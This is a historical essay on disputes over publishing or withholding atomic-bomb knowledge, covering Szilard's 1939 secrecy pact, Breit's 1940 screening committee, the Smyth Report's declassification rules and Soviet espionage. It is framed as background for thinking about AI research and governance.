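# Nuclear-era disputes over sharing technical information with less trusted states, and what they imply for AI research

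## What did a state need to know to build an atomic bomb, and who first tried to withhold it?

From 1939, scientists and governments argued over which knowledge about atomic energy to publish, which to keep secret, and which to share with chosen partners. The arguments began among a few physicists who feared that Nazi Germany would learn from their journals. Governments then took over the debate and argued about the Smyth Report, the official history of the bomb that the United States published in 1945; sharing the technology with the Soviet Union; an American law that made nearly all atomic information secret; and what to tell allies, civilian programmes and rivals.

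All of these disputes are about how much it should matter who reads a piece of information that would help any reader. A physicist who publishes a measurement helps friendly and hostile laboratories alike, and cannot take it back. Whether publishing it was wise depends on how much time it saves each laboratory and what each does on reaching its goal. The same question now arises with artificial intelligence, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons in governing AI.

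A recipient is any state, laboratory or company that gains from a piece of information, whether or not anyone meant it to. A state is less trusted if the holder of the information expects it to use the information against the holder's interests or without enough care. For the physicists of 1939 that state was Germany, and for the American government after 1945 it was the Soviet Union.

### Fission and fissile material

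A neutron that strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 can split it. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split more nuclei. If at least one neutron from each fission causes another fission, the result is a self-sustaining chain reaction. A controlled chain reaction can power a reactor, and one that grows fast enough causes an explosion. But uranium-235 makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction.

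A bomb therefore needs fissile material that does not occur naturally in usable form, and a state can produce it in two ways. The first is enrichment, which separates uranium-235 from uranium-238. This is slow and expensive because the two are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in weight. The second is to run a reactor, in which uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns by steps into plutonium, which chemists can extract because it is a different element. A reactor running on natural uranium also needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Heavy water and very pure graphite both work.

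Either route requires an industry. The historian David Holloway said in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some way in 1951. About 200,000 of them mined uranium in Eastern Europe, over 100,000 prospected and mined in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. The remaining 100,000 or so worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium works. In August 1945, Soviet planners did not know where their uranium would come from.

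Those figures matter for judging secrets because help speeds up a project only if it goes to the bottleneck, the slowest of the necessary tasks. A state still looking for ore gains little time from a better bomb design.

In the chronology below, the dates of the Soviet wartime orders come from *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), and the dates of the two American Acts come from Quist's *Security Classification of Information*.

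| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 1939 | Physicists abroad learn that Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann have split uranium in Berlin |
| April 1939 | Leo Szilard's attempt to halt publication on fission fails |
| March 1940 | Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, in Birmingham, calculate that a bomb needs kilograms of uranium-235, not tons |
| June 1940 | Gregory Breit's committee begins to screen American papers on fission |
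| July 1941 | The MAUD committee of British physicists reports that a bomb is feasible |
| 28 September 1942 | The Soviet State Defence Committee tells the Academy of Sciences to resume uranium research |
| 2 December 1942 | Enrico Fermi's graphite reactor in Chicago sustains a chain reaction |
| 12 April 1943 | The Soviet Academy founds Laboratory No. 2, under Igor Kurchatov |
| August 1945 | The United States bombs Hiroshima and Nagasaki and publishes the Smyth Report; Stalin orders a crash programme |
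| 1 August 1946 | The first Atomic Energy Act becomes law and creates the secrecy category of Restricted Data |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first bomb |
| 1954 | A second Atomic Energy Act replaces the first |
| 1958 | Congress amends the Act, and the United States and Britain agree to exchange weapon information |

### Four kinds of knowledge

To build an atomic bomb, a state needed several different kinds of knowledge, and it could have one kind without the others.

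The most basic thing a state needed to know was that an atomic bomb could be built at all. The bombing of Hiroshima showed this, and no censor could have withheld it. In May 1945 Kurchatov and Lavrenty Beria, the security chief who ran the Soviet project, were asking Stalin for only about 400 more people for Kurchatov's laboratory. Holloway dates the Soviet crash programme to the weeks after Hiroshima.

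A state also needed to know which routes to a bomb would work. In May 1940 Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, wrote a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new fissionable element, now called plutonium. A reader would have learned that a bomb could be made without enriching uranium.

The engineering details are more mundane than the basic science and far more numerous, and some cannot be deduced from first principles. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (Park, Herzele and Koeth, 2024) describes how manufacturers made graphite pure enough for Fermi's reactor. They changed the way they packed their furnaces and washed the workers' clothes in soap free of boron, which absorbs neutrons.

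The last requirement was tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and contact and that documents do not fully convey. Nikolaus Riehl, who had been the key figure at the German plant that produced uranium metal, went to the Soviet Union at the end of the war and helped set up the plant that made metal for the Soviet reactors. Holloway notes that he was the only German to receive the title of Hero of Socialist Labour when the bomb worked.

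The first dispute over secrecy was about whether a bomb was possible and how one might be made, since in 1939 there was no engineering to hide. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) lists the discoveries that made the bomb possible and divides them by whether their discoverers published them. By the end of March 1939, anyone could read that uranium splits, that it gives off neutrons when it does, and that uranium-235 is probably the isotope that splits. The unpublished results came later: a reactor would work with a suitable moderator, carbon was suitable, reactors could make plutonium, and enough uranium-235 could be separated for a bomb.

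### Szilard and Joliot, 1939

Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled from the Nazis to England, had worried about chain reactions since 1933, long before anyone knew of a substance that would sustain one. In 1935 he wrote to F. A. Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, proposing that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share their dangerous results only with each other. He had also patented his ideas and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. His colleagues were unenthusiastic, because they thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind, and suspected that he wanted the patent for the money.

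When the news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard discussed it with Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University as a refugee from Fascist Italy. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down a remote possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the French work on fission in Paris. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said he had proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss these things privately, and publish nothing if fission turned out to release neutrons. But Weart describes a tentative letter, in which Szilard told Joliot to expect a cable if the New York physicists agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot and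 mentioned that he was working on fission himself, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French concluded that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they announced in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

The Columbia group had found the same thing independently. They finished their papers on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi strongly disliked the idea but went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When the French note appeared, he said there was no longer any secret to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, on which a chain reaction depended. He also argued that if everyone else stayed silent,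 Joliot would have to join them, since they could read his results without sharing theirs.

On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist and a friend of Joliot's collaborator Hans Halban, cabled Paris with a detailed plan. Authors would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would go to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists promised their support, and Niels Bohr, though he doubted anyone could keep such a secret, drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold its results. A rival group in Washington agreed, as did the editor of the *Physical Review*.

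Joliot's team had many reasons to refuse the pact, most of them sensible given what they knew. They thought a bomb was many years off, if it ever came, and they were right about the kind people then imagined, which would have used tons of natural uranium. Industrial power looked much nearer, and they might lose the money to develop it if others published first. They found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to the pact, since its only backers, as far as they could tell, were two Central European refugees on the fringe of the Columbia group. Weart suggests that a letter from Fermi or Bohr might have carried more weight. Manuscripts circulating in four countries would surely reach Germany anyway. And an American news agency had just wrongly credited the Washington group with finding the fission neutrons before the French did.

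Joliot cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late", citing the news story. Szilard replied that the Washington neutrons were a harmless side effect. Joliot answered, "my opinion is to publish now", and Columbia released its own papers. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined, but the cables that Weart prints suggest that the news agency's story was the reason.

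On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate if anything made a chain reaction look easier than it was. In Germany the physicist Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. In Britain G. P. Thomson decided to warn his own government and began experiments on uranium. Weart calls the outcome disastrous, which is understandable given the German response. But the article also helped to start the British work that persuaded the American government, to which Thomson delivered the official British report that a bomb was feasible in October 1941. A successful pact would have delayed that work as well as the German government's alarm.

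### Breit's committee, 1940

Szilard had been unable to stop scientists from publishing on fission, but the war led those in Britain, France and Germany to stop after September 1939. Lew Kowarski, of Joliot's team, said in the Nuclear Museum's *World War II* that until then he and his colleagues had "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi, each side using the other's results. Papers on fission continued to appear in neutral America.

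Szilard appealed to the new government committee on uranium without success. He even suggested paying young physicists who held back their work, since not publishing does the most harm to people without an established reputation. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer told the scientists that they might censor themselves if they liked. By then Szilard had withheld a long paper of his own on reactors and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of neutron absorption in carbon that Fermi had made with Anderson, Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the senior physicist who had tried to settle the quarrel in 1939, overruled Fermi. Turner agreed to delay his plutonium paper. Then on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a report on the first step towards plutonium by two Berkeley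 physicists who had not noticed the connection with fission, and protests came from as far away as Britain.

Gregory Breit, of the University of Wisconsin, had meanwhile found a way to apply the restraint generally. He used his position on a National Academy of Sciences body to set up a committee on publications, took charge of its uranium panel, and wrote to the journal editors. Editors sent papers they were unsure about to Breit, who circulated them to the panel by mail. The journals published the harmless papers and held back the sensitive ones, which went to a limited number of researchers and would be published later under their original dates, with credit to the authors. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a system six months earlier, but France was falling.

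Breit ran a system that released results only to chosen recipients. It answered two of the objections of 1939, because colleagues who had a use for a result could still have it and nobody lost priority by waiting. Participation was always voluntary. Smyth congratulated the country's scientists on their complete cooperation, though he added that war work soon absorbed most physicists and left few papers to judge.

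Secrecy also hindered the people who kept the secrets. Quist thinks that Breit's reticence about research on fast neutrons, together with the uranium committee's failure to circulate an early draft of the British report, probably delayed the American bomb significantly. Szilard was harsher. He testified in December 1945 that the Americans should have realized in the autumn of 1940 that enough uranium-235 for bombs was within reach, but missed it because the government bodies that had taken over the work told each researcher only what his own task required. The British, who talked to each other, worked it out. Szilard believed that without the delay the United States would have had a bomb before the invasion of Europe. He was trying to persuade senators, and the date is a guess, but his complaint carries some weight because he had started the secrecy himself.

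### Whether the silence worked

Hatz reports that Katja Grace, who studied Szilard's campaign in 2015 for its relevance to AI, found that it had limited or ambiguous success at best. The evidence for success mainly concerns graphite.

In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi measured how readily carbon nuclei capture neutrons and got 3.0 millibarns, which was low enough for a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, in Heidelberg, got 7.5, plus or minus 1. A German colleague had calculated that a carbon reactor would not run if the figure was above 7.8. Bothe advised against graphite, and the German project turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough. Weart wrote that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist says much the same.

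Park and colleagues reexamined the German reports and found a more complicated story. Bothe had burned a sample of his graphite and measured the ash to subtract the effect of impurities. Boron escapes during burning, so he counted neutrons absorbed by boron as absorbed by carbon. Fermi ran the same test within two weeks of him, on a different graphite, and could not account for the missing boron either. Fermi's figure of 3.0 is close to the modern value of about 3.2, but Park and colleagues think he got there by luck, through errors in his method. When the Americans repeated the measurement in 1942, they got 4.9.

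The Germans caught the mistake. Wilhelm Hanle, in Göttingen, found the boron in April 1941, and the German Army knew of it by February 1942. Its reviewers still rejected graphite because they thought purer carbon was practically impossible to make. The Americans had found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania, and their war priority let them commandeer the largest American graphite maker. Siemens, the German supplier, had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940, three months before the Americans had any measurement to withhold. Germany was so short of all kinds of coke that its steelmaking suffered.

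If that account is right, publication would have saved Germany little time, because the secret concerned a route and the bottleneck was a raw material. But a figure of 3.0 published in the spring of 1940 would have matched Werner Heisenberg's theoretical prediction, and might have sent the Germans looking for cleaner carbon while the Army was still interested. Hanle did not find a sugar almost free of boron until March 1942, after the Army had made up its mind. Graphite was also only one of the project's troubles. Holloway told the Nuclear Museum that when Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked Heisenberg in 1942 what he needed, Heisenberg requested so little money that Speer decided the physicists were not serious.

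Friendly laboratories did not have the American measurement of carbon either. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed their lead and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Weart judges that the American measurement could have led them to a different approach too.

Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee in Birmingham, published the important paper on critical mass, the least amount of fissile material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction. He had wondered whether to publish it at all, but he sent it to a Cambridge journal in June 1939, and it appeared late that year. Reed, in *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, calls it the first detailed analysis of the problem. The paper contained only theory, and according to *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, an article from the American Nuclear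 Society, Peierls had not yet put any numbers into his formulae.

In March 1940 Peierls and Frisch did the calculation for pure uranium-235 and found that kilograms would be enough for a bomb. They did not publish the result. *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* (1940) warned the British government that Germany might well be developing the weapon already, since all the theoretical data were in print. The Soviet physicists Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton were also working from Peierls's article. They too arrived at kilograms, in a 1941 paper that went unpublished because of the German invasion, and Holloway says they emphasized how much Peierls had helped them. The article therefore contributed to both an ally's bomb and a future rival's. The Germans could read it as well, but seem not to have used it. *Predictions of critical radii for reactors and bombs 1939–45* (2025) counts at least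 seven attempts at such calculations in those years, including Heisenberg's. But Heisenberg concentrated on reactors, and in August 1945 he was still unclear about how much material a bomb needed.

Foreign journals also helped Soviet physicists more generally. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* (February 1941) urged military work on uranium and based its case on recent papers, "most of them published abroad".

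Kovalchuk and colleagues date the disappearance of atomic papers from the journals to the end of 1940. Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov), a young physicist who had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, was serving in the Soviet forces when he came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical notice, he noticed that the nuclear articles were gone and concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon.

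Flyorov wrote to Kurchatov in 1942, got no reply, and wrote to Stalin later that year. The Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov* quotes one sentence of the letter to Stalin in translation, in which he warns that once others have the bomb "there will be no time to decide who was guilty" of abandoning the work at home. It is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, though accounts of the Soviet project often open with it. Holloway traces the September 1942 order to resume research to intelligence about German work and to a draft by Abram Ioffe, the senior physicist who advised the government. A spy had passed a copy of the British report to Moscow in October 1941, months before Flyorov wrote.

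Flyorov's inference was correct all the same, and it shows a weakness of suddenly halting publication in an active field. He could tell from the missing papers that the Americans thought the subject worth hiding. He could not learn any measurements or a route to a bomb from their absence, and for those the Soviet Union relied on its own physicists and, increasingly, its spies.

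## Why did the United States publish the Smyth Report, and what did it give away?

Three years after Flyorov noticed their silence, the Americans published a history of the project some two hundred pages long. The War Department released it on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki and before Japan had surrendered. It became known as the Smyth Report after its author, Henry DeWolf Smyth, the chairman of the physics department at Princeton.

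### From commission to release

Smyth was a part-time consultant to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. In *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* (1962), he recalled discussing a public report in the autumn of 1943 with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and then with James Conant, the president of Harvard and one of the project's senior administrators. The idea went on to Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, and to General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project. Smyth got the job of writing the report in March 1944, though nobody knew whether the government would ever publish it.

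Smyth wrote the report in a Princeton office with barred windows and an armed guard next door. He planned to write as if there were no secrecy, then cut the secrets after someone had decided what had to stay secret. *Los Alamos and the Smyth Report* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces this process for the chapter on the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. Smyth included criticisms of the laboratory's location that he expected to be cut, because he wanted the draft to record that people held them. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, disliked the chapter and sent back a list of corrections, nearly all to passages that were never published.

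Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, checked the final draft paragraph by paragraph. Couriers carried copies to selected senior people on the project, some of whom had only a few hours to read it. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote in his diary on 1 August that the draft was "manifestly so big that I cannot possibly read it now" (transcribed by JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

The next day Stimson held a two-hour meeting at which Groves and Conant tried to reassure him that the report would give the Soviet Union nothing vital. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, could not see why anyone would want to publish such a report, and reading it alarmed him further. He changed his mind, and wrote that a report of this kind might be needed to protect the really essential facts. Wellerstein (2017), in *The Smyth Report*, gives a less cordial account, in which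 the British relented under pressure.

Truman decided on 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, that the report should be published. Bush recalled that the president listened to the arguments on both sides, stared at the ceiling, said "I regret that I have to make decisions such as this", and told them to release it. The army had already printed a thousand copies, which it gave to the press on 11 August for the next morning's papers. The intended title, "Atomic Bombs", was so sensitive that someone was to add it with a rubber stamp at the last moment. In the rush nobody did, and the subtitle became the title. Princeton University Press published its own edition in September, which was a bestseller from October until January.

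### The reasons for publishing

Bush and Conant wanted citizens to be able to judge what their government did with the bomb. From 1944 the project's leaders worried about the period between the bomb's first use and the laws and agreements that would govern it, when Congress and the public would have to make decisions about something they had never heard of. In the preface, Smyth wrote that responsibility for the nation's policy rested on its citizens, who could carry it out wisely only if they were informed. He wrote for engineers and scientists who could explain the physics to everyone else, because he did not expect the average citizen to follow it. In 1962 he found it hard to see how the country could have debated civilian control of atomic energy with less information.

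Groves wanted the report published to help protect the secrets that remained. About 500,000 people had worked on the project, by Wellerstein's figure, and many of them would go home and talk once the war ended. Groves told them in the foreword that the book contained everything that could safely be released, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without permission faced severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Physicists could therefore discuss any of their work that appeared in the book, but had to assume the rest was still secret.

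General Leslie Groves had learned at Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, that partial disclosure could help protect secrets. When he tried to keep the local newspapers from printing anything about the site, reporters dug up a good deal themselves, whereas a reporter given even a very limited story tended to be satisfied. He also pressed Smyth to name more people, because he feared that scientists and contractors who felt slighted would reveal secrets while claiming credit. OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, an account from the US Energy Department, describes the same reasoning, that releasing selected information would make the rest easier to protect.

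The limit also helped scientists know what they could safely share. In the 1990s Pavel Sudoplatov, a former Soviet intelligence officer, claimed that Niels Bohr had helped the Soviet project. The Federation of American Scientists replied that Bohr had disclosed nothing classified and had done little more than provide the published Smyth Report.

Smyth found it interesting that both people who wanted to reveal as much as possible and people who wanted to reveal as little as possible had supported the report. Neither motive determined how much it should contain, since a much less detailed report might have satisfied the newspapers and a much fuller one would have informed citizens better. To decide, officials relied on their belief that rivals would soon learn certain things whatever the United States did. Frank von Hippel, a physicist who works on nuclear policy, explains in a letter to the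 Princeton Alumni Weekly, *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation*, that the officials judged they could not keep secret basic science or the basic facts about the huge plants where the project had made its uranium and plutonium.

### The Smyth-Tolman rules

Smyth and Tolman turned that belief into a procedure, which Conant approved. Wellerstein dates the earliest written version to May 1945. Quist prints the rules and explains that an item had to meet at least one condition in each of three groups, although the text as printed has "or" between the second group and the third. In slightly shortened form they were:

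1. **Value.** Either (A) the item is important to a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or (B) it is of true scientific interest and likely to help scientific workers in the United States.
2. **Obviousness.** Either (A) competent scientists generally know it already, or (B) they can deduce or guess it from what is known, given that the project succeeded.
3. **Difficulty.** Either (A) it has no real bearing on the production of atomic bombs, or (B) a group of 15 competent scientists, at most 5 of them senior, could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

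Information on the actual construction of a bomb was excluded altogether.

The principle of gaseous diffusion, one of the methods the project used to enrich uranium, meets the conditions. If uranium in the form of a gas passes through a porous barrier, the lighter molecules get through slightly faster, so the gas on the far side contains a little more uranium-235. Nobody could understand what the project had built without knowing this, so the principle meets condition 1A. It meets 2A because, as Smyth pointed out in 1962, scientists had understood the principles of all the separation methods before the American project began. It has a bearing on making bombs, which rules out 3A, but it meets 3B because a college laboratory could easily work it out in a year. Smyth gave gaseous diffusion its own chapter.

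The metallurgy of plutonium, meaning how the metal behaves and how to work it, might well meet 1A, since people at Los Alamos had put a great deal of effort into it. But it fails the second group, because almost nobody outside the project had ever handled plutonium and scientists could not guess its behaviour. It also fails the third, because the work bears directly on the bomb and fifteen people in a college laboratory cannot study a metal they do not have. In the spring of 1945 Groves asked for the metallurgy and much of the chemistry to be removed for much the same reason, that the average scientist could not get the materials. Smyth passed this on to Oppenheimer and admitted that he was "not entirely clear how this criterion should be applied".

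Under these rules, a censor had to judge how easily someone could find a piece of information, but not which foreign state would gain from it. The only recipients the rules name are scientists in the United States, whose benefit counts in favour of release. The rival is an imaginary group of fifteen in a college laboratory, and no real government was much like that. The Soviet Union had first-rate physicists but did not know where it would get its uranium, so saving it a year of laboratory work might not have brought its bomb forward at all. A country with ore but hardly any physicists might have needed ten years to find the same information.

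Smyth wrote in 1962 that the importance of speeding up other countries' work had depended on a political judgment about their attitude to the United States after the war. But the rules had no place for such a judgment. Stimson and Truman had to make it for the whole report at once, and Stimson had just recorded that he could not read it.

The rules also judged each item separately. Condition 2B allowed the release of anything that competent scientists could guess, but they could guess many things about how to make a bomb, and some of the guesses were wrong. A guess becomes much more valuable once the United States government has confirmed it. Somebody may have noticed the problem, because as late as 31 July the wording changed from "can be deduced" to "will surely be deduced". The new condition was stricter, but readers could still compile a list of correct guesses from the report.

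### What the report left out

The censors removed most of the description of the work at Los Alamos. Smyth's published chapter on the bomb contains an administrative history, some very basic discussion of the design problem and a vague statement about one way of assembling the fissile material. It hardly covers anything after April 1943, and it omits implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb. Smyth warned readers at the start of the chapter that security prevented him from discussing many important matters.

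The omissions in the chapters on enrichment are harder to notice. According to Wellerstein, the one on gaseous diffusion doesn't explain how to make the barriers, which is still largely secret, and includes very little about how badly uranium gas corrodes a plant. An engineer would have needed to know both long before needing the equations. Wellerstein says the chapter might still look detailed to an untrained eye, because it explains the principles and works through simple calculations.

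Rebecca Press Schwartz argued in a 2008 dissertation that the report made the bomb look like the work of physicists because physics was easier to declassify than chemistry or engineering. She added that Smyth, a physicist himself, found the physics most interesting. In August 1944, only about a fifth of the staff at Los Alamos worked in divisions devoted to physics. For years after the report came out, Smyth received angry letters from chemists and metallurgists who could not find themselves in it.

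Elyse Graham went further in the Princeton Alumni Weekly article *How the First Historian of the A-Bomb Achieved a Misinformation Coup*, and von Hippel wrote his letter in reply, insisting that the information in the report was accurate. Graham is right that the report's selection of material gave the public a distorted idea of who built the bomb. But von Hippel's point matters more for a foreign government, because false statements might have sent a rival's engineers in the wrong direction. Smyth's account was true but left out most of the difficult parts.

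### Was the outline more valuable than the details?

The report still gave the general outline, and people have argued ever since about whether Groves was right to include it. He wanted to protect the details, and he thought anyone could learn from the newspapers which methods of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how. His critics thought the outline was the more important secret, because a country that knew which methods worked would discover the details once it started building.

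Leo Szilard was one of the first to object. He complained that Smyth had shown "the road along which any other nations will have to travel". *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011) quotes the line from Michael Gordin's book *Red Cloud at Dawn*. The objection was odd coming from someone who had spent the war complaining about Groves's secrecy, and Wellerstein thinks Szilard made it mainly to criticize Groves. But it could still be right, and Bertrand Goldschmidt, a chemist who helped to start the French atomic programme, made the same point from the position of a recipient. He called the report invaluable to any country taking up atomic work, since nothing matters more at the start of a large research effort than knowing which approaches can succeed. He still thought the Americans had been wise on balance to publish, because he expected that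 total silence would have led to leaks.

In 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the new Atomic Energy Commission, called the publication of the Smyth Report "a serious breach of security". In 1952 Dwight Eisenhower, then president-elect, complained that the report had even given the exact locations of the production plants.

Graphite illustrates the critics' concern. The German Army had rejected it for reactors because its reviewers thought nobody could make it pure enough. Smyth devoted an appendix to the Chicago reactor, which used graphite. After August 1945, a physicist anywhere could learn that such a reactor worked without measuring anything himself. He still had to find a manufacturer who could make graphite that pure, but he had a strong reason to keep looking.

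Gordin, a historian at Princeton, largely agrees with the critics. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2010), he said that most of what the Soviet project needed was public, including how many plants to build and the basic order of the processes. He ranked the Smyth Report first among the open sources, ahead of congressional testimony, interviews and newspaper articles. A reviewer in American Scientist found two important technical mistakes in his book, including that he seems to think reactors for making plutonium need enriched uranium. These mistakes are a reason to treat his rankings of technical information with some care, but they cast little doubt on his account of what Soviet officials translated and distributed, which rests on documents.

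The usual reply is that the United States had given away the main secret before it published anything. Quist counts the bombing of Hiroshima as the first declassification of atomic information and the bombing of Nagasaki, which revealed that plutonium could fuel a bomb, as the second. The Smyth Report was the third. Smyth called Hiroshima "the great disclosure". He argued that the basic principles had been in print since before the American project began, and that the only unknown was whether they would lead to a usable weapon. After 6 August everybody knew that they would, and any large industrial country with competent scientists and engineers could eventually make a bomb.

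This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the report revealed that a bomb was possible, but Szilard and Goldschmidt had a different complaint. A ruined city shows that some method works, but not whether the bomb's builders enriched their uranium by gaseous diffusion, electromagnets or some other means, or whether their reactors used graphite. (Nagasaki is a doubtful case because nobody can tell from the sight of an explosion which metal was in the bomb.) The Americans had pursued several methods at once, at enormous expense, because they could not tell in advance which would succeed.

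Smyth also argued that the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb very quickly even though the United States never released any official information about one. But Schweber and colleagues note that Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for Moscow from inside the project, had passed on hydrogen bomb mechanisms too, so the Soviet bomb is weak evidence of how a rival does without help.

Groves may have been relaxed about the outline because he expected the American monopoly to last a long time. According to Gordin, he eventually settled on an estimate of twenty years, partly because he had secretly cornered 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. With that much time, saving a rival some months of laboratory work would have seemed acceptable in return for a firm limit on what half a million people could say. The monopoly lasted only four years. Smyth doubted that anyone could work out how much time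 the report had saved the Soviet Union, which also had spies.

### Soviet readers

The Soviet government took the report seriously. Its translators had a Russian version typeset by mid-November 1945, and a publishing house for railway literature issued about 30,000 copies on 30 January 1946. Scientists and engineers across the Soviet atomic project received it, and several times they consulted it when they ran into difficulty. The report also reached people outside the project. Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn recalled having a copy for two nights in a labour camp, and later explaining it from memory to a scientific society that prisoners had set up in a Moscow cell.

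In September 1948 the American physicist Arnold Kramish compared the Russian text with the American ones. The first edition, a thousand copies printed by the army in August 1945, contained a sentence about reactor poisoning, in which some fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. Smyth had written that an unforeseen effect of this kind "very nearly prevents operation of the Hanford piles" (reactors). Groves had considered this a borderline secret and let it through, but he then changed his mind, and the sentence was left out of the Princeton edition in September 1945.

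The Russian translators said they had worked from the Princeton edition, and Kramish found signs that they had. But their version also contained the deleted sentence, word for word, so they had evidently read both editions closely. Kramish concluded that the secret was certainly compromised, and that the Americans should stop hoping Soviet readers had missed other careless remarks.

Groves made things worse by deleting the sentence. A reader could easily miss one remark about an unexpected difficulty in two hundred pages of physics, but anyone who compared the two editions would see that the censors had removed it, and could infer that the Americans thought it would help someone building a reactor. Flyorov had made a similar inference from the missing journal articles, but he learned only that there was a secret, whereas a reader of the Smyth Report could find the secret itself in the older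 edition.

Kramish's comparison does not prove that anyone in Moscow reasoned this way. The translators may have started from the August edition, which came out first, and never removed the sentence when they revised their text to match Princeton's. Either way, the deletion did not protect the information. The censors were also inconsistent, since someone who later compared his own copies found the sentence in the British edition of 1945 and in an American government reprint of 1947.

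Gordin says that Soviet scientists learned a lot from what the Americans had specifically omitted, while Wellerstein says that Smyth's readers mostly could not tell what was missing. Both can be right about different readers. An engineer with orders to build a diffusion plant would have noticed at once that the diffusion chapter omitted how to make a barrier, but someone reading it out of curiosity would not have.

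In 1962 Smyth still listed the poisoning at Hanford among the major secrets his report had not disclosed. He was right about the physics, since the report did not identify xenon as the cause or give its neutron absorption. But the first edition did disclose that a problem of this kind had nearly stopped the reactors, and a Soviet engineer could have read that in Russian since January 1946.

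## How much did spies and publications each speed up the Soviet bomb?

Nobody has worked out exactly how much time the Smyth Report saved the Soviet Union, whose officials were also reading stolen documents. But historians now know roughly what the spies sent, who in Moscow read it and what was delaying the Soviet project, which is enough to rule out some of the larger claims about how much each source helped.

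### What the spies sent

Soviet agents passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material from the Manhattan Project. Most of the famous material came from four men, one of whom never worked on the project.

John Cairncross was secretary to Lord Hankey, the British minister whose committee supervised the country's atomic work. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (2017), Haynes, a historian of Soviet espionage, says Cairncross saw all the reports that came to Hankey's office and passed them to the Soviets. One was the MAUD report, in which British physicists concluded that a bomb was feasible.

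Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist and communist who had fled to Britain, came to the United States with the British scientists. He worked on gaseous diffusion in New York in 1944, then moved to Los Alamos that August to work on bomb design. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a staff study for the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the American programme for Congress, ranks him far above the other spies because he had full access to both subjects and sent Moscow written figures on both. In June 1945, a month before the first American test, he supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

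Ted Hall, a junior physicist at Los Alamos, offered his services to the Soviet Union in the autumn of 1944 and described the same bomb. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, gave a Soviet officer a general report on atomic energy and small samples of uranium. When May confessed, he claimed that most of his information was of a kind about to be published anyway. The Joint Committee didn't believe him, since he had known far more than anyone had published even by 1951. But if May was telling the truth, his spying gave Moscow little more than early access to the contents of the Smyth Report.

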